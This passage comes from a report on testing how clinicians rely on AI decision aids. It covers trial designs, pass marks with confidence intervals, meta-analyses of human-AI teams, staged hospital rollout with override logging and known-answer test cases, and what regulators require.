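A trial that only compares a loop with showing no cues can't show whether the loop's timing matters, because the cues might help just as much at other times. Fukuchi and Yamada therefore compared their system, which chooses when to show an AI's confidence scores, with showing the scores at random times. For each of 60 distorted images of text, people chose whether to read it themselves or leave it to an AI that was right half the time. Participants' choices got worse as they saw fewer scores when the timing was random, but hardly got worse when the system chose the timing (P = 0.007 for the difference between the two trends).

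This is the best evidence here that selective timing can help, though the comparison was not a randomised trial. The 151 people who saw scores at random had taken part earlier to provide training data for the system. The researchers then recruited another 91 people to test it, of whom 52 passed a comprehension check and took part.

Srinivasan and Thomason compared showing explanations only when trust was low with showing them every time. The adaptive version did better, and constant explanations made doctors less accurate than no explanations. But the researchers tested significance only for decisions people made when their trust was low. Explanations can change trust, and therefore which decisions fall into that group, so the decisions they compared may not have been alike. The advantage may also have come from showing fewer explanations rather than from when they were shown.

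A convincing trial would assign people at random to the full loop or to one of these alternatives:

| Alternative | What it means if the full loop does better |
|---|---|
| No cues | The cues and their timing help in combination |
| A cue on every case | Selective cues are better than constant ones |
| The same number of cues, at the times when another participant received them | Matching the cues to this person's behaviour helps |
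| A cue whenever the AI is probably worse than the person, whatever the person's trust | Estimating the person's trust adds something |

The last alternative is the most important because it tests whether the hardest part of the loop is necessary. In the drone experiment, the system had information showing that the automatic inspection had become worse than people's own, so a simple message to everyone at the start of the storm might have worked as well as monitoring their choices. Testers should compare the arms on final accuracy, RAIR and RSR. The gap can't serve as the main outcome because only the full loop is designed to reduce it.

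## Setting a pass mark and checking it in real use

After a trial, a hospital has to decide whether the results are good enough to put the aid into use. The preregistered plan already states which outcome this decision will be based on. Before the trial starts, the hospital should add how large a gain or shortfall in that outcome would matter (the margin), and what harm would rule out the aid no matter how accurate people were on average.

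### A lead of six decisions

In the example of 1,000 decisions, clinicians with the AI score 80.6% and the AI alone scores 80%. This apparent complementary performance is a lead of only six decisions, because 72 of the clinicians' 138 overrides were correct and 66 were wrong.

Because both answered the same cases, the uncertainty depends on the cases where their answers differ:

standard error = √[72 + 66 − (72 − 66)²/1,000] / 1,000 = 1.17 percentage points

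95% interval = 0.6 ± 1.96 × 1.17 = −1.7 to +2.9 points

The trial does not show complementary performance, because the clinicians may have improved on the AI by almost 3 points or made its answers worse by almost 2. This range assumes that the decisions are independent. If each clinician's decisions were similar enough to one another to raise the variance by half, the range would widen to between −2.2 and +3.4 points. Testers would need about 30,000 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead this small.

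The comparison with clinicians working alone is much clearer. The advice corrected 154 wrong answers and made 48 right ones wrong, a net gain of 10.6 percentage points, with an interval from 7.9 to 13.3.

The right comparison depends on the hospital's options. If the law requires a clinician to make the final decision, the hospital can't leave it to the AI, and the aid is worth having if clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. If the hospital could let the AI handle some cases alone, it also needs to know whether clinicians using the aid do better than the AI by itself.

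### Turning the results into a verdict

Suppose the hospital sets five requirements in advance and counts each as met only if the whole 95% interval is on the right side of the limit.

| Requirement | Limit | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain over clinicians alone | At least 5 points | 10.6 (7.9 to 13.3) | Met |
| Accuracy difference from the AI alone | No lower than −1 point | +0.6 (−1.7 to +2.9) | Not shown |
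| RAIR | At least 60% | 70% (64% to 76%) | Met |
| RSR | At least 50% | 60% (51% to 69%) | Met |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | At most 5% of decisions | 4.8% (3.5% to 6.1%) | Not shown |

"Not shown" means a larger trial could still show that the aid meets the requirement or that it fails. The aid fails a requirement outright only if the whole interval is on the wrong side of the limit.

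The RSR result may not hold. If each clinician made 20 decisions, applying the earlier sample-size calculation's correction for similar answers from the same clinician widens the interval to between 49% and 71%, and RSR no longer meets the requirement. The comparison with the AI alone also depends on the limit chosen. With a limit of −2 points instead of −1, it would pass on the narrower interval but not on the wider one. A hospital that chose the limit and the interval method after seeing the data could therefore choose them to get the result it wanted.

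The hospital should set the margin according to how much accuracy it would trade for other benefits. It might accept accuracy a point below the AI's if it values having a clinician who can answer for each decision. It should also check that the margin is achievable. The rational benchmark in the example is only 4 points above the AI alone, so clinicians who merely choose between the two answers could not meet a requirement to beat the AI by 5 points.

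An aid is less likely to meet several requirements together than any one of them alone. If a good aid has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it has only a 33% chance of meeting all five. To have an 80% chance of passing overall, it would need about a 96% chance of meeting each one. A hospital with a small trial should therefore choose only the two or three requirements it cares about most.

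The harm limit has to include the error rate it is based on. The AI in the example is wrong in 20% of cases, and clinicians drop a right answer to follow its wrong advice in 4.8% of decisions. If the real product is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians respond to each error in the same way, that figure would fall to about 0.5%.

The most serious harms need their own limit, because 48 spoiled answers could all be trivial or could include a missed spinal fracture. Checking that limit takes many decisions. If testers observe no serious harm in n decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 decisions without any serious harm.

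### Why higher trust, agreement or accuracy is not a pass

The notice praising the aid's accuracy, one of the invented corrections compared earlier, raises three figures that a supplier might advertise. Clinicians' agreement with the AI rises from 86.2% to 91.9%, and their own accuracy from 80.6% to 81.5%. Suppose their trust also rises, so that they expect the aid to be right in 18 of the next 20 cases instead of 15. The aid is right in 16 of 20, so they have gone from underestimating it by one case to overestimating it by two.

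With the notice, clinicians also give up 72 right answers for wrong advice, up from 48, which exceeds the hospital's harm limit. Accuracy still rises because they accept right advice that corrects 33 more of their wrong answers. But patients would be worse off if each of the 24 extra switches to a wrong answer did twice as much harm as each of the 33 extra corrections did good.

### How often people with AI beat the better of the two

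*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that shortfall would be about 2 points.

There was some reason to expect the shortfall to disappear. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, and that it found gains in tasks where people created content but losses in decision tasks.

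Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. They used AI agents to find and read the papers, and combined 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). More capable AI has therefore not removed this shortfall on average.

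Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. The other experiments could show that AI improved people's performance, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone. The size of the shortfall is also uncertain, since leaving out 8 outliers among the 54 relevant experiments reduces it to 0.20. Choosing the better of the person and the AI after seeing both scores also favours whichever was lucky, which exaggerates the shortfall when the two are close.

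The automated method adds some risk of error, although a second AI from a different company checked 30 of the papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is of little use for judging any one product. People and AI did better together when they divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for new experiments, because studies that divided the work may differ in other ways too.

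The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict on an aid. In one example from the 2024 analysis, people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69% and the AI alone 73%. The aid improved people's accuracy by 14 points, which would benefit a hospital that had to keep a person in charge. But people with the AI were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) presents the result as a failure of trust calibration.

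In three of the seven sets of clinical data that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians using AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. These three were the X-ray study and two studies of endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera. The clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI in these three sets and less accurate than it in the other four.

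They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest that the main problem was instead clinicians overruling the AI when it was right. In those four sets, clinicians kept between 85% and 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but accepted right advice only 16% to 41% of the time.

Good reliance figures do not guarantee a good result, and a good result is possible with poor ones. In one of the successful endoscopy studies, which graded ulcerative colitis, clinicians had a RAIR of only 34% but scored 84% with the AI's help, compared with 83% alone and 80% for the AI alone. A hospital that required a RAIR of 60% would have rejected the aid even though clinicians using it scored higher than either did alone. A low RAIR is a better reason to improve the display or the training than to reject the aid. However, more than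 half of the net gain in that study (37 of 70 decisions) came from cases where the clinician and the AI had at first given the same answer, so a second look at the video may explain much of the gain.

The count of three successes is uncertain because it includes any set in which the final accuracy was higher, with no margin of error. By that rule, the clinicians in the 1,000 decisions would have succeeded too. The result of the other successful endoscopy study also depends on which decisions are counted. Campagner and colleagues used 10,580 diagnoses and found that the endoscopists were 80% accurate with the AI, compared with 73% for the AI alone. Henrique and Santos used about 2,000 fewer diagnoses of what appear to be the same videos, and by their figures the endoscopists with the AI did slightly worse than the AI alone.

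### Running the aid unseen, then releasing it in stages

A trial uses chosen cases, so a hospital should next find out how the aid performs on its own patients. It can run the aid on every new scan without showing the results to the treating clinicians, then compare the aid's answers with theirs once the diagnosis is clear. This shows how often only the clinician or only the AI was right, but not what clinicians would do with the advice, since they haven't seen it.

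An unseen run can make the aid look worse than it is. If a radiologist misses a tumour that the AI flags, she orders no biopsy, and the AI's correct answer may be recorded as a false alarm. The hospital should therefore ask experts who don't know which answer came from the AI to review a random sample of disagreements. They should also review some agreements, because about 12% of the 660 agreements in the example are shared errors, which wouldn't appear in a log of disagreements.

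If the unseen results match those from the trial, the hospital can show the advice to staff on one ward, then on others. If it chooses the order of the wards at random, it can compare wards that have the aid with wards that don't yet have it, using results from the same month. With a simple before-and-after comparison, the hospital might credit the aid with an improvement that came from a quiet summer.

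The hospital also needs a written rule for when to stop, such as after any serious injury in a case where a clinician followed wrong advice. It can't rely on RSR at this stage because too few cases count towards it. If the product is wrong in 2% of cases, 1,000 decisions include about 20 wrong recommendations, and clinicians like those in the example would start with the right answer in about 12 of them. An RSR based on 12 cases has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

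### Logging overrides and use

Campagner and colleagues recommend monitoring how often people disagree with an aid in use and how often they correct it. Counting overrides is not enough. If the clinicians in the example went from 138 overrides per 1,000 decisions to 70, they might have become complacent, or the AI might have improved. The share of overrides that turn out to be right helps distinguish these explanations, provided the hospital also reviews some of the advice clinicians accepted.

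For each case, the log should therefore record any first answer, the AI's advice and confidence, whether the user opened the advice, the final answer, the software version and, later, the diagnosis. If users don't give a first answer, the hospital can still estimate RAIR and RSR, as in a trial, by hiding the advice in a small random share of cases, if working without it is still acceptable practice.

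Whether people open the advice at all can be the most important thing to check. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial of SHAKED, an aid built on several language models, in a hospital emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two units, one with the aid and one without. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

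With each hour on shift, the odds that a doctor opened the aid fell by 28%. A doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at some point in a shift would have a 42% chance an hour later and 21% after four hours. The odds that a doctor used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

Yesil blames fatigue, which could explain the decline within a shift, though so could a crowded waiting room late in the day. Fatigue is a weaker explanation for the decline he reports from 68% to 30% over the study period, unless the doctors grew more tired each week. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors may have learned which patients the aid was useful for. Each cause would call for a different response, so the hospital should ask the doctors and compare the patients for whom they did and did not open the aid.

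The good safety record is also weak evidence about reliance. The researchers found no adverse events, but the aid produced so few inappropriate outputs that doctors had hardly any chance to follow bad advice. Even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with the aid, zero events would be consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 380.

### Cases with known answers

A hospital can observe more reactions to wrong advice by adding cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, the screener decides whether to stop the bag, and the software then reveals that the weapon was not real. The airport learns how often each screener catches a threat, which it could not learn from real weapons because so few turn up.

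For a decision aid, the hospital would add an old scan with a confirmed diagnosis to the normal queue, along with advice the aid actually gave on it. This is like seeding errors in a simulation, except that staff encounter them during their ordinary work.

Suppose 50 radiologists each receive two such scans a week for 12 weeks, one with right advice and one with wrong advice, for a total of 600 scans with wrong advice. If their initial readings are right in 60% of these cases, the hospital has 360 decisions from which to calculate RSR, about as many as the earlier trial needed in each arm. A radiologist who reads 300 real scans a week would see the aid's error rate rise only from 2% to 2.3%, so the added errors should hardly change how much she trusts it.

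The hospital has to keep these cases from affecting real patients' care. The software should identify each one as a test as soon as the radiologist finishes it, and stop the report from reaching a ward or a medical record. Staff should know that the hospital uses such cases, though not which ones they are. The old scans also have to look current, because a radiologist who recognises a test by an outdated image format may be more careful than usual.

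Telling radiologists the answer after each test case is fair to them and may teach them where the aid fails. But the feedback also changes the behaviour that the cases measure, so the hospital can't assume that staff who never receive test cases would do equally well.

### When to test again

A pass applies to one version of the aid, one kind of case and one group of users. Even a more accurate version can cause new harm. Suppose an update corrects 50 errors per 1,000 scans but makes 30 new ones, all on wrist fractures, where the old version was reliable. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, but radiologists who learned to accept the aid's advice on wrists may keep accepting it.

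| Change | What to repeat first | When to repeat the trial with people |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the AI | Run both versions on stored cases and compare their errors | If errors move to other kinds of case, or confidence scores change their meaning |
| New scanner or different patients | Run the aid unseen on the new cases | If accuracy falls, or people and the AI disagree more often |
| New staff or another specialty | Known-answer cases | If RAIR or RSR is outside the agreed limits |
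| New display or order of work | A small pilot | Always, because either can change how people use the advice |

Language models need particular care because a supplier may update one without changing its name. The hospital can ask for a fixed version and regularly run the same set of questions through it to check that the answers have not changed.

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a checklist for military testers. It includes checking whether developers have specified activity logs, a way for users to report problems, monitoring that shows when to retrain the model, and a procedure for replacing it. If there is no replacement procedure, testers should ask the developers to demonstrate retraining and replacement during live testing.

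Routine monitoring also produces false alarms. If the hospital tests for a change every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. The hospital can use a stricter level for the monthly check and treat an alarm as a reason to gather more known-answer cases, not as proof that the aid has got worse.

### What official bodies ask for

Official rules mainly cover how developers design an aid, and few require evidence that its users trust it to the right degree. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has focused on the technology's performance and reliability, not on how it works with its operators.

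The US Defense Department comes closest to asking for such evidence. Its guidebook for testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists calibrated trust among the areas where testing will be critical to avoid costly rework, but listing it does not establish a measure or a pass mark. The department's earlier strategy for responsible AI, which Mezzacappa quotes, aims to ensure soldiers' trust through training and a testing framework with real-time monitoring, confidence metrics and user feedback, but a programme could provide all of these and still have soldiers who follow wrong advice.

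The checklist by Pomales and Charnetzki has a similar gap. It scores how developers built the system. It also adopts a definition of trustworthiness that concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so an aid could do well on all three and still give bad advice.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. The article does not require providers to measure how often users follow wrong advice, and a warning about automation bias in the manual could help a provider comply even if it had no effect on users. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses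 that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Medical-device regulators expect tests with users. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends watching at least 15 people from each user group perform the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm, under realistic conditions. Fifteen people are enough to find many faults in a design. If a confusing button misleads one user in ten, there is a 79% chance at least one of the 15 will make the mistake. But 15 people are far too few to measure RSR, unless each person works through many cases.

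In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for medical AI that tell developers to focus on how well the person and the AI perform together, not just on the model. This comes closer to testing reliance than measuring the model alone, but a manufacturer could satisfy it by reporting only that doctors were more accurate with the device. A hospital that wants to know how doctors responded to the device's errors should ask the manufacturer how many cases fell into each of the eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, AI advice and final answer.
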